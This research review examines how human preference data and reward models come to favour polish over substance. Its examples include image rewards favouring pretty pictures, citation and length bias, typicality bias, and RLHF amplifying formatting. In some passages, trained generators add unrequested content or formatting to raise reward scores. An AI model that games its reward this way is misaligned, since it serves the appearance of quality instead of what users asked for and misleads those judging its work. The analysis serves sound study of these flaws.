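HPSv3 usually scored the conventional picture, which did not follow the caption, above the one that did. For a caption specifying a dim, noisy image, it gave the clean picture 11.56 and the dim, noisy one 0.17. The two models without preference training, which only match pictures to texts, did best, so the captions were not too hard for models of this kind.

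Most of the reward models still chose correctly more often than not, so the result doesn't support the claim that reward models generally put beauty first. It also complicates the explanation based on instructions, because PickScore learned from people who were told to follow their own preference, yet it did better here than ImageReward. Perhaps some of those people had asked for strange or ugly pictures and chose the ones that matched their requests.

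HPSv3's training data may help explain its score. According to *HPSv3* (2025), annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs to take part, and most of the training pairs had a confidence in the annotators' agreement above 95%. Guo and colleagues object that this filter removes disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up.

They ran a more tightly controlled test on emotion, generating happy faces and editing only the expression to make it angry, fearful or sad. Given a prompt describing the negative emotion, HPSv3 usually scored the happy face higher. It favoured the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

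The same thing happened with 2,928 real photographs that used blur, grain or harsh exposure on purpose. When the caption asked for the effect, HPSv3 still scored clean generated images an average of 5.9 points higher than the photographs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Guo and colleagues also report that about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, below the averages for most modern image generators. That comparison is weaker because the paintings and generated images had different captions, and there is little reason to compare scores across prompts when the model was trained on pairs that share a prompt.

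Generators trained on such rewards can inherit the problem. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained partly on HPSv2.1, failed to move its picture toward the unpretty caption about 64% of the time. But training on preferences doesn't have to cause this. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore showed no clear drop in success compared with the original model. Flux Krea, trained to its own developers' taste, followed these captions best of the Flux models, and Google's Nano Banana also did well.

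Guo and colleagues accept that the reward models identify pleasing images as their makers intended, so they don't call this a technical failure. They object to applying one average taste to a user who has explicitly asked for something else. A developer could justify making attractive pictures the default when a prompt doesn't specify a style, if most users want them, but that doesn't justify overriding an explicit request.

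### Unrequested additions

Generators can also raise their reward by adding something attractive. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained a generator on HPSv3 and then asked it for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes the same behavior with a different reward model, and also found that images drifted toward anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style.

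The favoured style varies. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) saw a drift toward photographic realism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. The team, mostly from Arena, trained a reward model on about five million of Arena's image votes. They found that it captured general appeal but largely missed details such as whether every requested object was present. Few votes are decided by any one such detail, so a reward model may learn little about it even from a very large collection.

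### Typical but wrong

An image can also score well because it shows a typical example of something. People regard a robin, for instance, as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built pairs of images in which the typical one is wrong. In one pair, the user wants a picture of an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One image shows a cockroach with the branch as requested, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong.

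They made 45,400 such pairs about animals, objects and people. In the pairs about people, "typical" refers to stereotyped associations between social groups and traits such as wealth or intellect. Six annotators judged 900 of the pairs, and the table shows how often the annotators and several models chose the correct image.

| | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 82% | 86% |
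| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% | 28% |

A model that overlooked the branch and had no preference between animals would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, so something made them favor the wrong image. GPT-5 and ImageReward may have failed mainly because they missed the error. Roy and colleagues also counted ties as failures, which could lower the figures for a judge that often gives both images the same score.

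The bias toward typical images probably doesn't come from preference training, since CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its text, had no such training and did about as badly as PickScore and HPSv2. The bias may come instead from the ordinary captioned pictures that models like CLIP learn from, which show far more cats than cockroaches. With attractive faces and unpretty pictures, by contrast, the models without preference training showed little or none of the problem.

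Typicality is also different from beauty, although the two are hard to separate in this example. Two automatic measures of technical quality rated the correct and incorrect images almost equally (76.3 against 76.2 on one), so sharpness and distortion don't explain the result. But those measures don't capture how much people like looking at a cat. Roy and colleagues also asked the annotators which image better matched the prompt. Some of them might have picked the cat too if they had been asked which image they preferred, as Pick-a-Pic's visitors were.

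## Why would people reward the surface?

Someone who picks the cat over the cockroach may have made a mistake by missing the error in the branch, or may have seen the error and still preferred the cat as a matter of taste. The recorded preference is the same in both cases, so a reward model learns the same thing from it.

Raters may reward style for at least four reasons. Checking whether a response is correct takes effort, so they may use presentation as a clue to quality. Text that is easy to read may feel more pleasant and more true. One attractive quality in a response may raise their opinion of its other qualities. Or they may want good presentation for its own sake, in which case the preference label isn't a mistake.

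### When checking costs too much

Checking whether trees release an "autumn hormone" takes a search and a minute or two, while anyone can see bold type at once. Suppose a rater can verify a share q of such pairs and always picks the right answer when they do. On the other pairs, the rater picks the polished answer with probability p. If the polished answer is wrong, it wins with probability

(1 − q) × p

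If raters verify 30% of pairs (q = 0.3) and pick the wrong answer in 80% of the rest (p = 0.8), the wrong answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the votes. The majority label is then wrong, although no rater wanted a wrong answer. At the same p, raters would have to verify more than 37.5% of pairs for the right answer to win most votes.

Collecting more votes makes the label more likely to be wrong. If each rater checks independently, a majority of three picks the wrong answer about 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 89%. Agreement between raters also doesn't show that they checked. In a pilot study for *DeepFact* (2026), experts verified the claims in long research reports. Their attention faded during the session, and second annotators whose field was even slightly different often deferred to the first.

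Relying on polish can still be sensible. If the polished answer is the right one in 80% of all pairs, the same rater would choose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 65% if they guessed whenever they couldn't check. A dataset built this way would look fairly accurate overall, but most of its labels would be wrong on the pairs where polish and correctness conflict.

People seem to rely on quick checks. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run the code, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). Judging a program by its behaviour on easy inputs is a similar shortcut to judging it by its appearance.

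Citations allow a closer test, because a reader can see a citation at a glance but has to open the source to learn whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from members of the public on answers that drew on web searches. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions, mainly from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. Both papers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's style control does.

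| Feature | Weight among the public | Weight among researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that don't support it | 0.273 | −0.154 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Members of the public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers rewarded the supporting ones and penalised the rest. We would expect this if the public mostly counted citations and the researchers had a better idea of what the cited papers said.

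The two analyses differed in more than the raters' expertise. SciArena gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed most formatting from their answers, so researchers had fewer surface clues to follow. SciArena's figure for unsupportive citations also includes sources that contradict the claim, while the figure for the public covers only irrelevant ones. Both analyses are also correlational.

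Some of the researchers' apparent preference for longer answers may also have been a preference for more content. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and adjusted for how much each answer said that the other didn't. After this adjustment, length had no clear effect, while an answer with one standard deviation more unique content won 4.2 percentage points more often. Researchers also favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total.

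Scientific questions alone don't produce this pattern. On the platform that *OmniScientist* (2025) describes, answers with more citations consistently received higher preference scores and often beat answers that discussed a few important works. *OmniScientist* doesn't establish how expert the voters were, so they may have resembled Search Arena's public more than SciArena's researchers.

### Easy to read, easy to believe

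A rater who uses polish as a clue is making an inference, even if a hasty one, but polish may also affect raters without any inference. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that the more easily people can process something, the more beautiful they find it. They call this ease processing fluency.

Their theory has four parts:

- Things differ in how easily people process them. Symmetry, contrast, repetition and typicality all help.
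- Ease feels good in itself.
- People treat that good feeling as information about the thing they are judging.
- The effect is stronger when the ease is unexpected and its source unknown, and people discount the feeling if they trace it to something irrelevant.

One of the experiments they review tested the last two parts. Participants saw a word before each picture of a common object. They liked a picture of a lock more after "key" than after an unrelated word, presumably because the related word made the picture easier to process. The experimenters also played background music. The preference disappeared when they told participants that the music might influence their feelings about the pictures, but remained when they said only that it might affect how easily things came to mind. People therefore seem to rely on the pleasant feeling rather than on the ease itself.

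Fluency can also affect judgements of correctness. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, showed people addition problems made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was right. People accepted more sums, both right and wrong, when the patterns were symmetrical. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, people should have rejected more of the wrong sums. But the experiment used fast decisions about simple patterns, so the effect on someone reading two paragraphs about chlorophyll could be much smaller.

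Experts may also be swayed by beauty. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman recount how the mathematician Hermann Weyl became convinced that his gauge theory did not describe gravity, but kept it because it was beautiful. Physicists later used its mathematics in quantum electrodynamics. The psychologists caution that as many beautiful theories may have turned out wrong as right.

Fluency fits some of the evidence from preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues' Prolific voters disliked jargon and liked lists, which are usually easier to read. Fluency fits less well with Wu and Aji's experiment, where crowd workers favoured long answers, which take more work to read.

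The theory can explain cases like this, but the explanations make it hard to test. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point to a body of research that links liking to features that are hard to process. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argue that people can like complex things that turn out easier to process than expected, and that training makes complex things easier to process. Both explanations are plausible, but they let the theory fit a preference for either simple or complex answers. Showing that fluency drives preference data would require measuring how easily raters read each answer, which none of the chatbot experiments described so far did.

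### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a good impression of any one trait, not just an attractive face, can raise people's judgement of the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. The original trait doesn't have to be easy to process, so a warm tone could make an answer seem more accurate just by making the rater think well of it.

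If so, asking raters to score correctness separately from style won't fully separate the two, because the style may already have raised the correctness score. Something like this could explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked fewer factual errors in assertive text. But the workers may instead have taken confidence as a sign of knowledge.

The study of attractive faces has the same ambiguity. The photographs differed little in fidelity, so attractiveness may only have broken a tie. A clearer case would be a rater who finds the error in an answer and still scores its accuracy too high because it is well written.

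### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters prefer familiar, predictable text when correctness is equal, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measured how typical a response is by the probability a base model gives it. A base model is trained to predict a huge body of text but not on preferences, so it gives high probability to wording that resembles what people commonly write.

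They assume that a rater's reward for response y to request x has three parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, α is the weight on typicality, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a request. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

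To estimate α, they needed responses that were equally useful but not equally typical. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues picked out 6,874 pairs in which two responses to the same request had the same correctness rating. If that rating captures true usefulness, r_true cancels when one response is compared with the other, and so does ε. That leaves a Bradley–Terry model with a single term:

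P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token, so a response doesn't count as less typical merely for having more tokens to multiply together.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in rated correctness instead, α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

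The effect is modest but clearly above zero. It is less certain that familiarity alone explains it, because the study matched responses on *rated* correctness, and two responses with the same rating can still differ in accuracy. A large base model may assign a higher probability to the more accurate one, since it was trained on a great deal of true text. The halo effect could instead make the estimate too low. If familiar wording had already raised the correctness ratings, matching on them would hide part of the bias. The regression also has no term for length, layout or tone, so typical responses may have won partly because they were better organised.

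Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more probable one about 54–62% of the time. The pairs weren't matched on correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The researchers attribute the bias to processing fluency and related effects, such as people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how easy the responses were to read or how familiar they were to the raters. A rater might also choose conventional wording because it suits the task, as in a business letter.

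They go on to argue that typicality bias helps cause mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving nearly the same output. In one of their examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road every time. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy among equally useful responses is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

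Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours responses that were already common. If the base model would choose one of two jokes 60% of the time, γ = 3 raises that to 77%. The HelpSteer estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

However, most of the narrowing may not come from preference data. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at each stage of training, and measured how surprising each story was to the other family's base model. After the models learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 24.9% less. After preference training, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%.

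On this measure, all the narrowing came before the preference data. The example answers may have come from models already trained on preferences, in which case human taste would have entered earlier, through those answers. The drift continued during preference training when measured by how familiar the stories were to each family's final model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that imitation training can produce too little variety or too much, depending on the model and dataset.

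Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the same models judge pairs of stories. Training barely changed how much they favoured the more predictable story. The estimated increase was under one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training can therefore make a model write more conventionally without making it prefer conventional writing much more.

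### When presentation is what people want

A rater who chooses the polished answer often hasn't made a mistake, although everything above assumes they have. If two answers are equally correct, the rater should choose the one that is easier to use. Arenas generally present their votes as preferences. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, because only the person who asked knows what they wanted. Termignon and colleagues likewise designed the French government's leaderboard to reflect preferences rather than performance on tasks.

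Some evidence suggests that people want different things from different answers. In Search Arena, the weight on length was 0.156 for requests to look up a fact, less than half the 0.334 for all requests. Someone who asks for a date probably wants only the date, while someone who asks for an analysis may want several paragraphs. But the figures would also fit if people use length as a clue to quality, since they would need that clue less for a date, which is easier to check than an analysis.

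Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. Three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the user in 68% of cases. The other 32% may include both users' mistakes and votes that reflect purposes the experts didn't know about.

A preference for a wrong answer is harder to defend as a matter of taste, though it is sometimes possible. Someone who wants a bedtime story about leaves might prefer the answer with the hormone, but someone who wants to know why leaves change colour presumably wouldn't, once they knew the hormone was invented.

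### Telling error from taste

If raters choose polished wrong answers because checking is hard, they should do so less often when they have more time, better tools or more knowledge. If they simply like polish, these changes should make little difference. The effect of each change is harder to test than it sounds.

Experimenters have to assign the time raters spend, because comparing slow raters with fast ones can't show what extra time would do for either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected values that an AI system had suggested from tables, and those who spent longer in total also made more unnecessary corrections. This doesn't show that extra time does harm, since people who find a task difficult may both take longer and make more mistakes.

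A tool helps only if people use it well, as the students with their 2.4 tests show. The votes people cast after running code can't settle the question either, because there is no comparison group.

Expertise poses a different problem because it can change taste as well as knowledge. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman report that people with art training tend to prefer complex, asymmetrical designs, while people without it prefer simple, symmetrical ones, and neither group is making an error. So when researchers and the public weigh citations differently, that alone doesn't prove the public is mistaken. The public also barely distinguished citations that supported a claim from those that didn't, which is stronger evidence of a mistake because it's hard to see why anyone would want an irrelevant source.

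As a more direct test, researchers could tell some raters, chosen at random, which answer contains the error and what it is. Raters who had used polish as a clue to correctness should then switch to the plain correct answer, while those who cared more about polish should not. Researchers could also tell raters that a coin toss had decided which answer got the bold type and lists. Layout would then be no evidence of quality, and raters would have a reason to discount any pleasant feeling it gave them, but anyone who simply likes lists would still choose them. Both tests could be run on pairs with planted errors, such as Wu and Aji's, by adding one sentence to each group's instructions.

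## How does training turn a slight tilt into a strong preference?

Across a whole dataset, raters' labels usually favor bullets or length only slightly, whether the raters choose bulleted answers out of taste or by mistake. But a chatbot trained on those labels can end up using bullets in almost every answer. Most of that increase happens after the raters have finished labeling, and some of it doesn't depend on their taste.

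### Length comes first

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how a slight preference for length grows during training. They trained reward models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which of two answers to a technical question counted as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately unhelpful one, so nobody had to compare them.

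| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | Correlation between length and score | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same request. They measure something different from the percentages, although Wang and colleagues cite these results as a case of reward models amplifying a mild imbalance into a strong correlation. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win slightly more often could give scores that correlate perfectly with length, even if every gap between scores was tiny. The WebGPT model's correlation of 0.72 therefore means that length accounted for about half of the variation in its scores, not that the model exaggerated how often long answers win.

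To see how this happened, Singhal and colleagues examined each training pair. They subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference over several passes through the data. A large positive average means the model was confidently right about the pair, and a large negative one means it was confidently wrong. Most pairs stayed near zero, so the model never learned much about them.

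They then grouped the pairs by this number and counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The share rose steadily with the model's confidence in the preferred answer. When the model was confidently right, people had usually preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, they had usually preferred the shorter one and the model had picked the longer one. If the model had mainly judged content, and seemed to favour length only because good answers tend to be longer, its confident mistakes shouldn't have followed length so closely. But the analysis can't rule out that the model was responding to the extra information in longer answers.

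Singhal and colleagues also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model seems to have learned little from WebGPT apart from length, although the smaller dataset may explain some of the drop. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

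Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *A Science of AI Must Study Training Dynamics* (2026) reviews evidence that they first learn differences between the averages of two classes, then how features vary together, and only later subtler patterns. A difference in length is a difference in averages, while whether an answer describes chlorophyll correctly depends on how its words combine. The review cautions that networks may favour simple patterns because they are common in the data, not because they are simple. Either explanation predicts that networks would learn a difference in length early.

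Learning an easy feature can also weaken the training signal for a harder one. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model's training loss falls as soon as the model captures one familiar pattern, even if it has learned nothing deeper. Similarly, a reward model that gets many pairs right by length has less error left to correct by checking facts.

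Models sometimes exaggerate the tilt in their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work on image classifiers that linked gender with particular activities more strongly than their training pictures did. The size of the exaggeration depended partly on whether gender or the activity was easier to recognise. It didn't shrink steadily as the dataset grew, so collecting more of the same data isn't a reliable fix.

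### A few hundred pairs are enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced a format preference into training data. They took a public dataset, removed every pair in which an answer used the format being tested, and added a small number of new pairs in which the preferred answer contained bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models on the mixtures and tested them on 200 other pairs that differed only in that format.

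| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted ones, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough to raise the win rate of lists from about half to more than three-quarters.

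However, the planted pairs were unusually easy to learn from. The two answers differed only in format, the formatted answer always won, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted this pattern. Ordinary preference data contains many pairs where the plainer answer wins. The experiment shows that a reward model needs little data to learn a format preference when nothing opposes it, but it doesn't show that any 1% imbalance will have this effect.

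### Labels without a rater

Style can predict the labels even when nobody has expressed a preference for it. To save money, some developers have a large and a small model from the same family answer every request, and automatically label the large model's answer as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit that differs between the two models then becomes a clue to the label. If the large model uses a feature in a share p_L of its answers and the small one in a share p_S, someone who looked only at that feature could recover the labels with accuracy

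accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_L − p_S|

If the large model used bold type in 80% of its answers and the small one in 20%, bold type alone would identify the "better" answer 80% of the time. Adding more requests wouldn't change this, because the two models would still use bold type at the same rates.

The clues can be very strong. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B to 82% of requests. In a dataset that drew on many models and an LLM judge, the preferred answer was longer 55% of the time. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, not including length, of answers to school maths problems. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

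The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With data from a single pair of models, the policies learned to tell preferred from rejected answers about 27% more accurately than with the many-model dataset, but improved less on tests of maths, code and factual knowledge. This would be expected if the policies had learned the two models' habits. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't change those habits directly. A further test gives the explanation some support. When the researchers drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge, average scores rose for three of the four policies.

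### From a gap of 0.64 to every answer

Suppose now that a reward model learns the tilt exactly as it appears in the labels. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted, structured answers won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that used only this feature would learn a score gap of

gap = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

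Putting 0.64 back into the formula gives 65.5%, so the reward gap matches the rate at which raters preferred structure. But a policy that maximises the score can gain 0.64 on any answer by adding structure, so it adds structure every time, even though raters preferred the unstructured answer in more than a third of these pairs. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a gap of 0.06 would lead to the same behaviour.

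*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the general result: that 2026 survey gives a theorem under which a policy with no restraint puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, at strength β, the best policy changes the odds of a structured answer as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × (0.655 / 0.345)^(1/β)

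*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the rule to starting models that use structure at different rates.

| Structured answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 99.8% | practically 100% |
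| 10% | 17.4% | 98.5% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 86.0% | practically 100% |

If β were 1 and the policy started out using structure half the time, training would lead it to use structure as often as raters preferred it. At the usual settings, it would use structure nearly always. These figures assume that training runs to completion and that only structure affects the score. Real training runs stop earlier, and their rewards depend on many other things.

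This sharpening isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that if raters disagree because some make random mistakes, giving extra weight to the majority corrects those mistakes. The same arithmetic would turn a 65.5% lean toward correct answers into nearly perfect correctness if the policy could always write a correct answer, but often it can't. Any chatbot can add bullets to an explanation of why leaves change colour, but the explanation may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe format as usually easier for a policy to manipulate than quality.

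The starting model also has to show the feature at least occasionally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that applies to any feature an answer either has or lacks. When training is weak, the change in how often the policy uses the feature is roughly

change ≈ (1/β) × p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it)

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. The middle term is 0.25 when p is a half, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and zero when the model always or never uses the feature. Training on the reward can amplify a habit, but it can't create one from nothing.

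The averages in this formula cover all the starting model's answers, not counterfactual pairs. A feature can therefore spread just because it tends to accompany high-scoring answers, even if the reward model doesn't respond to it. If a model's best explanations contain bold type, training will tend to increase its use of bold type. Under stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues show that a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can then make a feature spread even though it lowers scores on average.

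Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. If one answer in ten contains a list and the reward model rewards only lists, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will contain a list 81% of the time.

### What happened in training runs

Singhal and colleagues' results match this prediction. After reinforcement learning, average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the rise in score remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may be higher because answers there were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

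They also removed the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. Language models that imitate human raters then compared the resulting answers with those of the untrained policy.

| Dataset | Wins after training on the reward model | Wins after training on length alone | Wins for the longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
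| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training with a reward for length alone worked about as well as training with the reward model's score. The simulated raters may themselves favour length, which would inflate both results. But that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the model before this training did worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were even longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

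Zhang and colleagues used their reward models with planted biases to train policies. In one experiment, the starting chatbot already used bold type and lists heavily, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained on preference data that contained no formatted answers.

Formatting increased more when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round with 20,000 requests produced about as much formatting as a single pass over 60,000 requests with prewritten answers, and later rounds added more. In each round, the policy writes new answers that already contain more of the favoured format, then learns from the highest-scoring ones.

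Rewards for correct answers can also teach format early on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features while it trained on maths problems. The features that grew in step with the reward mostly represented line breaks, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. In the short run, the model's accuracy rose steeply under strict marking, which required a particular answer format, but stayed fairly stable under lenient marking, so the model was mostly learning to present its answers in the required way. This isn't reward hacking, because the format was part of the task, but it again suggests that presentation is quicker to learn than mathematics.

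### What the starting model brings

A reward model may get some of its preferences from pretraining rather than from its labels. Pretraining is the stage in which the underlying language model learned from ordinary text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this earlier learning remains in the reward model.

Researchers asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word-piece in the vocabulary as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of such questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and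 the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The difference between them narrowed quickly at first, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training on 77,000 pairs. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

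This evidence concerns one-word answers and moral vocabulary, so it doesn't establish that reward models inherit a preference for polished writing. But Christian and colleagues found a hint of one when they directly compared the chat versions of Gemma and Llama. The item that most distinguished Gemma, ahead of "Love", was the Markdown marker that opens bold type. Because these were chat versions, the tendency may come from later training instead of pretraining. Still, a developer who builds a reward model on either of them starts from a model that already has formatting tendencies.

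Inheritance might also explain why Zhang and colleagues' reward model slightly favoured bold type (57.5%) after training on data without any. The model started as a Llama chatbot that often used bold. But the test used only 200 pairs, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fein and colleagues mention earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average, which also suggests inheritance.

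### Writing changes more than judging

Training that makes a model write in a certain style might also make it favour that style when it judges other models' work. Each generation of judges would then push the next generation of writers further towards that style. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested part of this idea by having OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge each other's stories. Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges.

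It did change the judges in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how a story's length affected its chance of being chosen. Assuming that they used natural logarithms, their estimates imply these changes, in percentage points, for a story twice as long as its rival:

| Judge and question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, "more creative" | +0.3 | +7.5 |
| Zephyr, "more creative" | +8.4 | +14.0 |
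| OLMo-2, "better" | −4.8 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr, "better" | +4.9 | +12.1 |

Length mattered more after training in every case, but OLMo-2 increasingly favoured the shorter story when judging which was better. The fully trained judges were also more affected by the stories' order when asked which was more creative.

After training, "creative" was no longer a reliable criterion for judging stories. Before training, OLMo-2 and Zephyr rated an intact story as more creative than the same words in random order 95% and 88% of the time. After training, those figures were 48% and 40%. At an intermediate stage, Zephyr chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which story was better, the same models still reliably chose the intact one.

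The study used only ten story prompts, and its judges were prompted language models, not reward models. Its pairs also mixed stories written at different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories by better-trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by having one model write less predictable stories, but several of those stories contradicted themselves, which would have given a judge good reason to mark them down.

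### OpenAI's goblins

A style can also become more common without any change in a judge's taste if developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents such a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

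The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. They rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations where the user had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made those mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language that would undercut pretension, so some whimsy was to be expected.

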